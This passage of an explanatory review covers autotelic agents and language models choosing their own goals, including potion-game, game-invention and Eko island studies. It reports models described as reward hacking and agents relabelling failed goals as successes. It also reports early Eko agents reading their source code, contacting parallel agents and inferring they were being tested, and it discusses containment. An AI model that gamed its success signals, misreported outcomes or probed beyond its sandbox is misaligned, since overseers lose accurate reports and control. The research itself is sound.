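If the newest version gives the agent a 45 per cent chance of growing a carrot and the oldest gave it 30 per cent, the progress is 0.15. For growing a desk, both give about zero, so the progress is zero too.

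This method suits invented goals because it doesn't need a separate record for each one. With 9,000 descriptions in 10,000 episodes, the same wording would rarely have come up often enough for LMA3 to measure its progress on it. Gaven and colleagues tested the estimator on goals it had not trained on. On average, its predictions were off by 0.01 for grasping objects, 0.05 for growing plants and 0.08 for growing herbivores, but by 0.30 for growing carnivores, the hardest task. A method that tracked every goal separately had no record of the new goals, so it estimated their success rate as zero and was off by 0.98 for grasping objects and 0.78 for growing plants.

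The researchers also replaced all of the goals part-way through training. When they did this while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent kept practising them. When they did it while the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no such advantage, and a method that used expert-defined groups of goals found something learnable sooner because it could set aside all the impossible goals as one group.

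Carta and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MAGELLAN, replace the other crude part of LMA3, its dictionary. In HERAKLES, a language model chooses subgoals from those that a small, fast controller can already reach. When the two achieve a larger goal together, the controller trains on the whole sequence of actions and gradually learns to reach that goal without help. The language model can then use that goal as a single step in a longer plan. Like MAGELLAN, HERAKLES starts from goals and success tests that already exist.

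Choosing goals by learning progress would also make an agent less vulnerable to the errors of a judge like LMA3's. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the measured success rate on an impossible goal stays at 9 per cent, so the measured progress is zero and the agent drops the goal. Measured progress on achievable goals shrinks to 82 per cent of its true size, which hardly changes how they rank. As with IMAGINE's learned test, the protection fails if the errors grow, because the increase would look like learning. Learning progress also doesn't exclude goals that people don't want, so an agent would still practise wasting food until it stopped improving.

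## Do models invent and choose goals as people do?

ELLM, OMNI and LMA3 all depend on a language model proposing and picking goals much as a person would, an assumption their designers left largely untested. To test it, researchers need to know which goals people come up with when nobody gives them any. Psychologists have little such data because they set participants' goals in most experiments.

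Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, collected human goals by asking people to make up games. Volunteers explored a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks, furniture and smaller objects, then invented a single-player game with a scoring system. They described it in ordinary English, could try it out and revise it, and took about 44 minutes on average. The researchers discarded duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, leaving 98 games.

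A scored game is a goal in the full sense because it includes a test of success. Davidson and colleagues add that any goal can become a game if achieving it earns points, though they accept that goals and games are not quite the same.

People relied on common sense about objects. They mostly threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls or throwing the laptop. One person who wanted to throw a beach ball specified that it should land on the bin, since it was too big to go in. The games shared many parts. The researchers counted 126 kinds of part, such as "the player holds an object at some point". The five most common accounted for almost half of all uses, and 63 appeared only once.

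### One game as a program

Davidson and colleagues translated each game by hand into a small programming language, which they adapted from a language for giving goals to planning software. Every program has sections on how to play and how to score, and may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

An earlier version of the paper, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), includes the code for a game of throwing a ball from the rug into a bin.

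| Part of the program | What it checks |
|---|---|
| `exists (?b - ball ?h - hexagonal_bin)` | There is some ball, b, and some bin, h |
| `once (and (on rug agent) (agent_holds ?b))` | At one moment the player is on the rug, holding b |
| `hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b))` | For a while after that, b moves and the player isn't holding it |
| `once (and (not (in_motion ?b)) (in ?h ?b))` | At one moment after that, b is at rest inside h |

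Suppose a player earns one point for each success and makes three throws. The first ball, thrown from the rug, settles in the bin and scores. The second bounces out, so it doesn't meet the last condition and doesn't score. The third lands in the bin but doesn't score, because the player threw it from the bed instead of the rug. The total is one point.

The code has no term for throwing, so it treats a throw as a ball that moves while the player isn't holding it. A player who stood at the edge of the rug and let a ball drop into the bin would also score, though someone watching might call that cheating.

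*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study by many of the same people, collected 394 more goals in a simpler game, where the player launches a ball among bins, boxes and conveyor belts. Each launch gets its own score. A scoring rule can give points once for meeting a condition or once for each different object that meets it, so a shot that breaks three boxes could earn the points once or three times. Some goals include things to avoid. For example, one participant gave ten points for landing in the top bin and took away five for touching a portal. People were poor at predicting how hard their own goals would be. Their difficulty ratings rose slightly with the precision a goal required (a correlation of 0.22), but only after they had tried the goal.

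Writing goals as programs removes the guesswork about success that IMAGINE's agent faced when it swapped words. If `bed` replaces `hexagonal_bin` in a program, the test for success changes too, and a computer can run the new test on any recording of play. It is still unclear whether a person would think of the new goal or care about it.

The tests also have to match what the inventors meant. To check this, Davidson and colleagues ran the programs on recordings of the participants' own play. Of the 98 participants, 86 fulfilled at least one part of their own program and 56 fulfilled all of it. That is moderately reassuring, since some of the others may have failed at their own game. But the researchers left out games that needed too much interpretation, and they say it isn't obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school".

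### Recombining the parts

To generate new games, Davidson and colleagues needed a measure of how human-like a program is. They gave each game g the score

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) is a list of 89 features of the program, each between 0 and 1, and θ is a list of weights. Some features check whether the code resembles the code of people's games, piece by piece. Others check for sloppiness, such as an object that the program introduces and never uses. Two of them draw on the recordings, and measure how many of the relations in the program, such as a ball on a desk, ever came about while people were playing.

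The weights come from comparing good games with spoiled ones. The researchers made 1,024 spoiled copies of each human game by deleting a random piece of its program and growing another at random in its place. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −log( e^{f(g⁺)} / (e^{f(g⁺)} + Σ_k e^{f(g_k⁻)}) )

where g⁺ is the human game and the g_k⁻ are spoiled ones. With a single spoiled copy, the loss is 0.69 if the two games score the same and 0.13 if the human game scores two points higher.

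A search procedure then looks for programs with high scores. It keeps a grid of 2,000 cells, each for a different kind of game, such as one that combines throwing with stacking. It starts from random programs rather than human ones. At each step it makes an altered version of a game from the grid, for instance by exchanging a piece with another game. The new version goes into the cell for its kind if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. The search ends with one game of each kind.

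Half of the 2,000 games scored higher than the median human game, but this means little by itself because the search was maximizing that score. A more telling result is that 76 per cent of the full system's games consisted entirely of parts that somebody had achieved during play, compared with 29 per cent when the researchers removed the two features based on recordings. Recombination alone mostly produced goals with at least one part that nobody had achieved, much as IMAGINE came up with the goal of growing a lamp by swapping words.

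### How people rated the results

The 98 human games fall into only 47 of the 2,000 cells. Davidson and colleagues call a generated game "matched" if it shares a cell with a human game and "unmatched" if no human game is of that kind. They had 100 new participants rate 30 games of each sort and 30 human ones, without knowing which was which. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, include these:

| Question | People's games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
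|---|---|---|---|
| Do you understand it? | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Would it be fun to play? | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Is it creative? | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Is it human-like? | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Matched games did not differ significantly from human ones on any of the seven questions, and they weren't copies. The researchers checked which recordings of play satisfied some part of each game, and the overlap between a human game and its match averaged 0.35, where identical games would score 1.

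Unmatched games did worse on understanding, fun and human-likeness. One tells the player to aim golf balls at a bin, then deducts four points for every ball that lands there. Another gives 40 points for each dodgeball in the bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs also in it. Each instruction makes sense on its own, but it is hard to see why anyone would combine them. Games close to human ones can have the same problem. One matched game also rewards throwing balls and penalizes getting them in the bin.

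The similarity between human and matched games may be overstated. The raters barely agreed with one another on human-likeness, scoring 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they could easily have missed a small real difference. After controlling for the system's own scores, people's games were rated more human-like than the matched ones, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The raters also read descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs, for both human and generated games. This treated both kinds of game alike, but it may have made the human games seem less human. On average, they were rated below "moderately human-like".

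The gap between human and unmatched games is probably larger than the table shows, because the researchers sampled 40 unmatched games and left out the ten with the lowest scores. Almost 98 per cent of the cells in the grid are unmatched, so a system like this, if it ran freely, would mostly produce games far from anything people had invented.

Games that scored higher on the measure of human-likeness seemed to raters easier to understand, more fun and more human-like, but also less creative. The highest scores went to simple ball-throwing games, the most common kind in the human data. Language models similarly tend toward the most common idea.

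### GPT-4o in a room full of objects

Davidson and colleagues' generator shows that a computer can learn a usable idea of human-likeness from 98 examples. Because the generator isn't a language model, it doesn't show whether language models already have such an idea. *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o and people the same task.

In one study, 180 people were shown a list of objects in a living room and asked to pass the time with them. Four gave meaningless answers, which left 176. Each person invented at least three activities and gave each one a name, a goal and a way of scoring. Some saw 32 objects, and others saw 25, without the most obviously entertaining ones, such as dice and a basketball. The room also contained another person for some participants and a mannequin for others. Participants filled in questionnaires about their values and their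 style of thinking. GPT-4o did the task either with only the instructions or with a particular participant's questionnaire results added.

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Activities with music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Activities for several players, when another person was there | 58% | 29% | 24% |

When GPT-4o was given a profile, 74 per cent of its activities were classed as "mental and artistic". People spread theirs more evenly across the categories and proposed activities such as a pillow fight or a guessing game with the other person. Seventy-five raters compared the activities and judged that GPT-4o's needed more thought and less use of the arms and legs.

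People who valued openness to change came up with activities that raters found slightly more novel and more fun. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o did not reproduce such patterns, even when a profile gave it the same information about a person. They suggest that describing someone's values in a prompt can't replace values that actually guide the choice.

The raters found GPT-4o's activities more novel and more fun than people's. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to training on human ratings, which rewards engaging answers and discourages dull ones like resting or cleaning. The comparison may also have favoured GPT-4o, because the raters judged only its first activity for each profile but everything people had written, including their third and fourth ideas.

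Nearly all of these findings concern the kinds of activity GPT-4o favors rather than whether its activities make sense. The activities were easy to understand, and people enjoyed reading about them. But a household robot that took its goals from such a model would often choose music and writing, and seldom choose housework or spending time with people. The study covers one model from 2024, and Lu and colleagues say that others need testing.

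### Choosing among six potions

Lu and colleagues collected ideas in one sitting, so their data can't show how people move from one goal to the next as they improve. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, by Gaia Molinaro and three colleagues at Berkeley and Amazon, studies this progression. Its human data come from an earlier experiment in which 175 people played an alchemy game.

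The player's possible goals are to brew any of six potions. Each recipe uses two or four of the four available ingredients in a particular order, which the player can only find by trying. A random guess has a one in 12 chance of being right for a two-ingredient potion and one in 24 for a four-ingredient potion. After 12 practice rounds, the player has 144 rounds to brew whatever they like, and learns after each attempt whether it worked. The player then takes an unannounced test on all six potions. Participants got nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them was their own idea.

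Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text and had five models play it 50 times each. Four were general models, and the fifth, Centaur, had been through extra training on data from psychology experiments so that it would behave like a human participant. The measure of variety in the table is the entropy of the player's choices,

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of free rounds spent on potion i. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who divides the rounds equally among all six.

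| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of goals | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Same goal as in the last round | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Two-ingredient potion chosen | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Correct in the free rounds | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

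People tried most of the potions, worked out recipes and then seem to have practised them in turn, which is why they did better in the test than in the free rounds. GPT-5 was right far more often than people in the free rounds, but its score fell sharply in the test. Its variety of 0.12 is what a player gets by brewing one potion in 141 of 144 rounds and three others once each, and in at least half of its runs it never chose a second potion. Its test result is close to what one would expect from a player who knows one recipe and guesses the rest. In the paper's sample prompt, four of the six potions need two ingredients, and if the known recipe is one of those, the expected score is (1 + 3/12 + 2/24) / 6, or 22 per cent.

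On average, Claude picked two-ingredient potions about as often as people did, but only because it nearly always chose the first potion on the list, which was sometimes easy and sometimes hard. It then repeatedly failed to brew that potion. When the researchers kept the rules but changed the story from potions to acrobatic moves, Claude's success rate in the free rounds rose from 7 to 45 per cent, though it still stuck to one goal.

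Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen as reward hacking, which means collecting success signals without doing what the signals were supposed to encourage. That seems a little harsh, because the prompt introduces a game about creating potions, and a model that keeps creating the same potion has followed it. But people could also have followed the prompt that way, and they got curious about the other five potions. An autotelic agent that let GPT-5 choose what to practise in this way would mostly practise what it could already do. Choosing goals by learning progress would prevent that.

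### The model that came close, and attempts to help the others

The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which repeated goals about as often as people, shared their preference for easy ones and rotated through the potions as they did. It also learned nearly every recipe. But its choices were slightly less varied than people's, and its runs were far more alike than people were. Human scores on the surprise test had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, compared with 3 for Gemini. Molinaro and colleagues also measured how far each run was from the most similar human player across all their measures. Every model, including Gemini, was further from its nearest human than people were from theirs.

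Centaur was closer to people in variety than GPT-5 was, but this doesn't show that it chose goals as people do. Despite its training on human data, it changed goals more often than people did, learned little and behaved rather erratically.

The researchers then tried two common remedies. In one, three of the models reasoned in up to 100 words before each choice. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, choosing the same potion as before 98 per cent of the time. Qwen's variety rose from 0.20 to 0.73, still less than half the human figure. Gemini learned faster and then switched between potions more than people do.

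The other remedy was to tell the models to behave like a university student taking part in a study for course credit. This made almost no difference to GPT-5 or Qwen. Gemini overshot, completing ten full rotations through the six potions per run, compared with two for people.

One objection to these results is that people saw a colourful game on a screen while the models got text. In an additional run, Molinaro and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 play a copy of the online game in a web browser, with the instructions that people had received. It chose two-ingredient potions 93 per cent of the time and repeated its last choice in 84 per cent of rounds. Unlike GPT-5, which had repeated recipes that worked, GPT-5.4 often repeated ones that didn't, so it was right in only 27 per cent of the free rounds and 18 per cent of the test. The researchers call this run exploratory because a model that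 misreads a web page may appear to be making odd choices.

The companies have since replaced every model in the study, including GPT-5.4, the newest. Gemini's results are a reason to expect some later models to choose goals more as people do, and Molinaro and colleagues say new models need testing as they appear.

### When it matters that models differ

The potion experiment isolates the decision about what to practise next, and for how long. Players choose among six potions that the experimenters wrote, so they don't invent goals. Each potion has an exact test, and it doesn't matter to anyone which one a player brews. The experiment therefore leaves out most of what made self-set goals go wrong in earlier systems, such as meaningless sentences, bad tests and goals that people would object to.

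That is the language model's job in OMNI, so the result bears more on OMNI than on LMA3. But the model in OMNI predicts which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, whereas Molinaro and colleagues had the models choose for themselves or play a student. On survey questions, Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 came closer to people's answers when it predicted them than when it answered in character. Prediction might also work better in the potion task, but Molinaro and colleagues didn't test it.

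A second task in the study shows that choosing as people do also isn't always good. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and a net can hold only one kind. Each round brings a new offer of each kind, and anyone who switches loses what is in the net. People tend to stick with their first choice long after switching would be better, so an agent built for this task should give up sooner than they do. GPT-5 stuck with its choices even longer than people did, and Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 runs. Centaur switched too readily and filled an average of 20 nets, compared with 39 for people. Gemini was about as persistent as people and filled about as many nets, although Molinaro and colleagues point out that the original data were public and may have been in its training text.

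Molinaro and colleagues write that the danger lies in ignoring how far, and where, models and people differ. Their most serious example of a model setting goals badly is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended because it suggested weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Losing weight is a very common goal, so a model that matched the general population perfectly might well have suggested it too, and it would still have been the wrong goal for the people using that service.

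## Eko: language-model agents left on an island without a task

Language models in the potion game chose from a list of six goals, but Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents no list in *Is this machine playing?*. The team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put agents called Eko on a small simulated island, left each one there for thirty hours, and recorded what it did. The thirteen agents in the main experiment ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

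### A body, a notebook and a description of a character

Each agent combines Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with a simulated body and a folder of text files. The assistant moves the body by typing six commands: walk, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. When it looks around, it gets a long list of the name, position, size and colour of everything on the island, but no pictures.

The island has raised platforms of various heights. The tallest, a column called the Spire, is too high to reach with a simple jump. The agent can carry, stack and throw twelve small cubes, a rock and a ring. If the rock lands hard enough, new cubes appear. The agent receives no score for anything it does.

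Every hour, a program wipes the agent's conversation and resets the island. Only the files remain, including a log of events and a record of what the agent has learned, so the agent starts each hour by reading its own notes.

The agents had no task, but they had instructions. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) quotes Cloos as saying that the team wanted as few constraints as possible. The few constraints there were all pushed the agent toward doing something. A file called SOUL.md described the agent's character, with lines such as "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to keep doing whatever it wanted. The hourly wipe also kept the agents busy, because without it they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

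### Human pastimes with twelve cubes and a ring

Agent 9 reached the top of the Spire in its second hour by stacking cubes on the rock and jumping from the stack. In hour 4 it spelled EKO on the ground with 31 cubes, most of which it had made by throwing the rock. In hour 5 it threw the ring too hard, lost it in the ocean and built a heart out of stones in memory of the ring. Later it laid the ring flat on a ledge and threw cubes at it from below, which it called basketball. It also set up ten cubes in a triangle and bowled the rock at them. From hour 15 on it mostly laid patterns on the ground, including a sundial, a hexagram, Orion and the Southern Cross.

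These activities are human customs carried out with the objects available. The agents kept bowling conventions that nothing on the island requires, such as ten pins, a triangular layout and, in agent 9's notes, a foul line. The volunteers who invented games in the study by Davidson and colleagues also mostly threw and stacked things, but they didn't hold ceremonies. Wright reports that agent 2, after losing the ring, the rock and a cube to the ocean, laid out a memorial of four cubes, walked to each point of the compass and then stood at the centre for the rest of the session. It later built a temple with an altar.

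The thirteen agents started from identical conditions and took up many of the same activities, but they divided their time differently. Eight reached the Spire, one of them only in its last hour. Four built a tower of ten or more cubes. Agent 12 never stood on a platform and instead drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session it checked its list of earlier figures and picked something missing, such as a butterfly, an hourglass, or a sailboat to go with an anchor. Agent 12 came up with this procedure itself, whereas LMA3 had a built-in generator that prompted for a new goal before every episode.

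### Goals that make sense only on the island

Some goals have no close human model because they depend on the island's rules. An agent that walks off the edge reappears at the starting point. Agent 9 wanted the ring around its body, but its body was in the way when it tried to place it. It put the ring on the starting point instead, walked into the ocean and reappeared inside it. Agent 1 piled cubes on top of the Spire by throwing them from about sixty metres away, although it knew how to climb up and carry them. It kept a table of where the cubes landed for each aim.

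Agent 1's work on throwing is the clearest case of an agent going beyond what people had prepared for it. A cube thrown straight up from the ground can't reach the top of the Spire, but one thrown in the middle of a jump can. Agent 1 came across this in hour 6, when it expected a jump throw to reach about 26 and the cube went above 32. It guessed that a thrown object takes on some of the thrower's speed. If so, a throw made while falling should reach a lower height than one made standing still, even though it starts from higher up. The standing throw had reached 19.55, and the falling throw reached 16.27.

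The island's code confirms the guess. An object leaves the hand with velocity

v_object = s · d + 6 · up + 0.35 · v_body

where d is the direction of the throw, s is its speed (at most 10), "up" is one unit upward and v_body is the velocity of the body. A full-strength upward throw from standing leaves at 16 units per second. If the body is rising at 20 units per second, the throw leaves at 23, and the cube rises about twice as far. If the body is falling at 10, it leaves at only 12.5.

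Six of the thirteen agents worked this out and tested it. The designers didn't know their island allowed it. They had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to write the code from a general description, and Codex added the last term without being told to.

The agents' explanations weren't always this good. One concluded that the ring flies further than other objects because its shape is more aerodynamic, but the island has no air. Agent 1 called a delay between jumping and throwing "OPTIMAL" without trying any shorter ones.

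### What thirty hours of notes were worth

To test whether the agents had learned anything, Cloos and colleagues gave them four tasks they had never been assigned, with one hour for each. Thirteen newcomers with the same model and empty notes were given the same tasks. The model did not change during the thirty hours, so any difference had to come from the notes.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
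|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar, but two agents managed only four cubes | Similar, and nobody built fewer than five |

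These scores are the strongest evidence in the study because they are measured in cubes and seconds. They show that experience on the island helps, but not that play teaches more than practice at assigned tasks would, because no group spent its thirty hours on assigned tasks.

The researchers then deleted single pieces of knowledge from the notes of three agents and ran the tasks again, five times with the full notes and five times with the shortened ones. Agent 2 had recorded that throwing the rock makes new cubes. Without those entries, its average fell from six towers to two, which is what the original twelve cubes allow, and its other scores stayed the same. Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing during a jump and then needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire. It also got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them up, which is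 slower but more reliable. The three agents were selected cases, but each deletion affected the skill it was expected to affect.

The third deletion improved the agent's performance. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them into position instead. After the researchers deleted this note, agent 7 built taller towers.

A false note can also limit the goals that an agent sets. Agent 12 measured an early jump at about 0.02 metres and wrote that jumping was useless for climbing, with the label "verified". It added that climbing was a dead end and not worth more time, although the other agents regularly jumped onto platforms. The template for the notes told agents to rewrite a belief as soon as something disproved it, but this note discouraged the attempts that could have disproved it. The mistake probably contributed to Agent 12's long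 series of ground drawings. Agent 9 had made a similar error, recording that the rock could not be placed, but it happened to try again from a different height and so reached the Spire.

### A juggling record that the agent took back

In its twenty-second hour, Agent 10 noticed that its own success test was wrong, whereas IMAGINE and LMA3 had no means of noticing such errors in theirs. It was trying to juggle two cubes by throwing them straight up and catching each one with the pick-up command. Its program reported ten successful cycles, and the agent recorded the achievement and built a "Juggler's Monument" out of four cubes around the rock.

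It then tried fifty cycles, and the program reported fifty out of fifty in 2.4 seconds. But a single cube takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, and the agent noticed the contradiction at once. After the first real catch, the program had been grabbing each cube again within about 80 milliseconds of letting it go, before it had gone anywhere. Most of the earlier ten cycles had probably been false catches too.

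The agent cancelled the record and made the test stricter, though nobody was there to object. With a pause of 1.4 seconds between cycles, it failed in the second cycle. With 2.4 seconds, it completed ten cycles in 30.7 seconds, and the cubes really flew each time. It was not allowed to delete the old entry from its log, so it added a correction and replaced the faulty recipe in its other notes.

The agent's success test was unfaithful, in the sense used for the earlier systems, and the agent repaired it. The program counted every pick-up as a catch, even if the cube had not been in the air. The agent could recognize the error because it had learned from its training text what people mean by juggling. IMAGINE's agent learned both the meaning of its goals and its test for them from the same few sentences, so it had nothing to compare the test with.

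The researchers selected this single case, and the absurd time revealed the error. If the agent had stopped after ten cycles, the false record would have remained, along with a monument to it.

At other times agents changed the goal to fit the result. Agent 1 planned to lay eight cubes in an octagon, but the last one ended up in the middle, and it called the result a wagon wheel with an open gate. When a small tower collapsed, it called the scattered cubes a meditation garden. It planned a circle of six stones around the Spire, found a position blocked, settled for a triangle and described the gap as intentional. This resembles hindsight relabeling, except that the agent does it in prose and to count its own goal as met. The relabeling is harmless when nobody asked for an octagon, but someone who had asked for one would want to know that the attempt had failed.

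### Whether to call it play

Cloos and colleagues think "play" is the right word for what these agents do. They draw on classic accounts by the historian Johan Huizinga, the philosopher Bernard Suits and others, and look for four signs of play.

- The player adopts rules that it doesn't need. Agent 1 put eight cubes around a monument and went round the whole circle by hopping from one to the next without touching the ground.
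- Activities come back in new versions. The same agent's game of throwing and catching one cube turned into several kinds of juggling over the following day.
- Objects stand for something else. Agent 10 laid out a clock face, and when it was four o'clock in the real world, it stood on the dial as the hour hand.
- The player pursues goals for their own sake and drops or changes them easily, as agent 1 did with the octagon.

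In this account "autotelic" describes an activity that someone pursues for its own sake, whereas robot researchers use the word for an agent that sets its own goals. An agent that practises whatever improves its skills fastest chooses its own goals, but its practice looks more like training than play. Eko has no reward to maximize and no policy that learns from one. It comes closer to play as Huizinga and Suits described it, at least from the outside. Phillip Isola, a member of the team, told Wright that Eko seemed to him like an animal, "but an alien animal". The researchers make no claim about whether the agents enjoy what they do.

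Most of the evidence for the four signs comes from other language models. For the timelines of activities, Claude Opus 4.7, the model that had driven the agents, sorted the records into a fixed list that the researchers had drawn up after watching replays. The list has entries such as "basketball", "mandala" and "constellation", and an "other" entry for the rest of each category. The timelines therefore can't show how much of the behaviour had no human counterpart, since any such behaviour would be sorted under "other".

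Claude Opus 5 scored each episode from 0 to 100 on each sign of play, using descriptions of ordinary human play as a guide. It was not told which model the agents ran on, and it could count only what an agent had physically done, so talk about games did not raise the score. Agents on Opus 4.7 had a total score about five times that of agents on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The team reports no comparison with ratings by people.

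In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) had six models rate the same 18 agent records on a ten-point scale for signs of conscious experience. A single record could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on the rater, and the ratings correlated only weakly (0.23). Consciousness is much harder to judge than whether an agent stacked some cubes, and whether it was pretending to be the hand of a clock is somewhere in between.

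### The persona and the model

An agent that reads that it is curious and easily bored may only be playing that role. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents on Opus 4.7 without SOUL.md and with a system prompt that did little more than name the folder and the island's instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This suggests that the persona does not explain that range, but the experiment did not test the rest of the set-up, because these agents still had the templates for their notes, the hourly reset and the message asking them to continue.

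The persona also wasn't enough to produce the behaviour in other models. Five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, and five on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, running in Kimi Code, had the full persona and the same thirty hours but took up far fewer activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time tidying their files or resting. A judge looking for episodes of play found about 38 per agent for Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5.

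The choice of model thus made more difference than the description of its character. The three groups also used different coding assistants, each with its own standing instructions, so the models may not account for the whole gap. Either way, language models don't all do the same thing when nobody tells them what to do.

### Agents alone with a memory, a folder or an office

Szeider had found the same a year earlier with agents that had no body and almost nothing to act on. They could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. He told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but also that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and existed in cycles. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

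The agent gave itself a project in seven runs, ran experiments on its own behaviour in four, and philosophized about what it was in seven. No agent asked for more abilities. GPT-5 and o3, both from OpenAI, chose projects every time. One o3 agent studied how ants find food, thought of adding a "negative" scent to a computer method based on ant trails, and wrote and debugged code for it but had no way to run it. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized every time. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by sending a message, read its notes instead, and reported the failed prediction as an exciting discovery.

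Szeider attributes these habits to the models' training, not to self-awareness. The surroundings probably contributed too, since an agent with only its memory and a prompt about its own existence has few other subjects to explore. A later Claude model that had cubes and a rock built things, though the change of model may also be part of the reason.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and explicitly told it to propose a task for itself in each run. The model could read and write files, and the prompt encouraged it to be curious. It proposed programming exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a test for prime numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in the model's training text.

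Their agent often repeated tasks because it didn't record that it had done them, or recorded the result without the task. Its tasks varied most when it recorded the task, action and outcome together. When a person asked for something more novel, the next task improved, but the agent didn't save the advice and soon lost it. Eko's agent 12 likewise avoided repeating its drawings by keeping a list of them. These observations are informal and without counts.

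More recently, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed agents among other people's work. They built four sets of office files, for a city budget, hospital staffing, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each set contained problems that someone ought to deal with, such as reviews awaiting a decision. Ten models, most of them small or at least a year old, received prompts such as "Do what you want." The agent read the records in 97 per cent of these runs. In 80 per cent of the runs, it wrote nothing and kept going, mostly reading, until the run ended.

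| Study | Model | Surroundings | Did the prompt ask for goals? | What the agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | Six large models of 2025 | A memory and an operator | No | Projects, self-experiments or philosophy |
| Nachkov and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | A folder of files | Yes | Beginners' programming exercises |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | Ten mostly small or older models | Office records | No | Reading without acting |
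| Cloos and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | An island with objects | No | Building, climbing, games and patterns |

Leaving someone else's records alone is often better than playing with them, even if the office agents may look dull beside those on Eko. Few of the office agents gave that as their reason, however. Agents stated that the files should stay as they were in under 1 per cent of the runs, and that they needed an instruction, which they had no way to request, in 32 per cent. Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, produced something in 90 per cent of its runs, most of it boilerplate. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32 per cent of its runs, and in 13 per cent of its runs it left a file that contradicted the records.

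### Safe playgrounds

The team designed the island so that nothing an agent did could last longer than an hour or bother anyone, because early runs had shown that this was necessary. In those runs, the agents could reach the rest of the computer. Some read the island's source code, and others found agents in parallel runs and started interacting with them. Some also worked out from the names of the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment, and began to write notes about what the researchers were testing. In the later runs, each agent worked in a sealed environment connected only to its own island, and the team could replay everything it did from a recording.

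Cloos and colleagues see a tension between play and control. Agents start play by themselves, and an agent more inclined to play might follow instructions less well and be harder to oversee. They recommend developing play alongside existing safety methods, with extra monitoring and containment while an agent is playing. They compare the agent to a child, who should be free to explore in the right place and do as told elsewhere. Their examples of the wrong place are a car on the road and a robot in a factory.

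The comparison depends on the agent knowing which kind of place it is in. The island experiments don't test that, because the agents were never anywhere else. A fence around the playground works without that knowledge, but only while the agent stays inside.

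## Proposals for tying self-set goals to what people want

The agents on Eko could do no lasting harm because each ran in a sealed world that reset every hour. Homes and shops don't reset, and roboticists worry that a robot choosing its own goals there may spend a lot of time on skills its users don't need, or do things they object to. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) call this the autonomy-alignment problem in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. A robot that chooses its own goals can learn things its designers didn't foresee, but the drives behind this learning, such as novelty and learning progress, don't depend on what the robot is for.

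### Creativity and control

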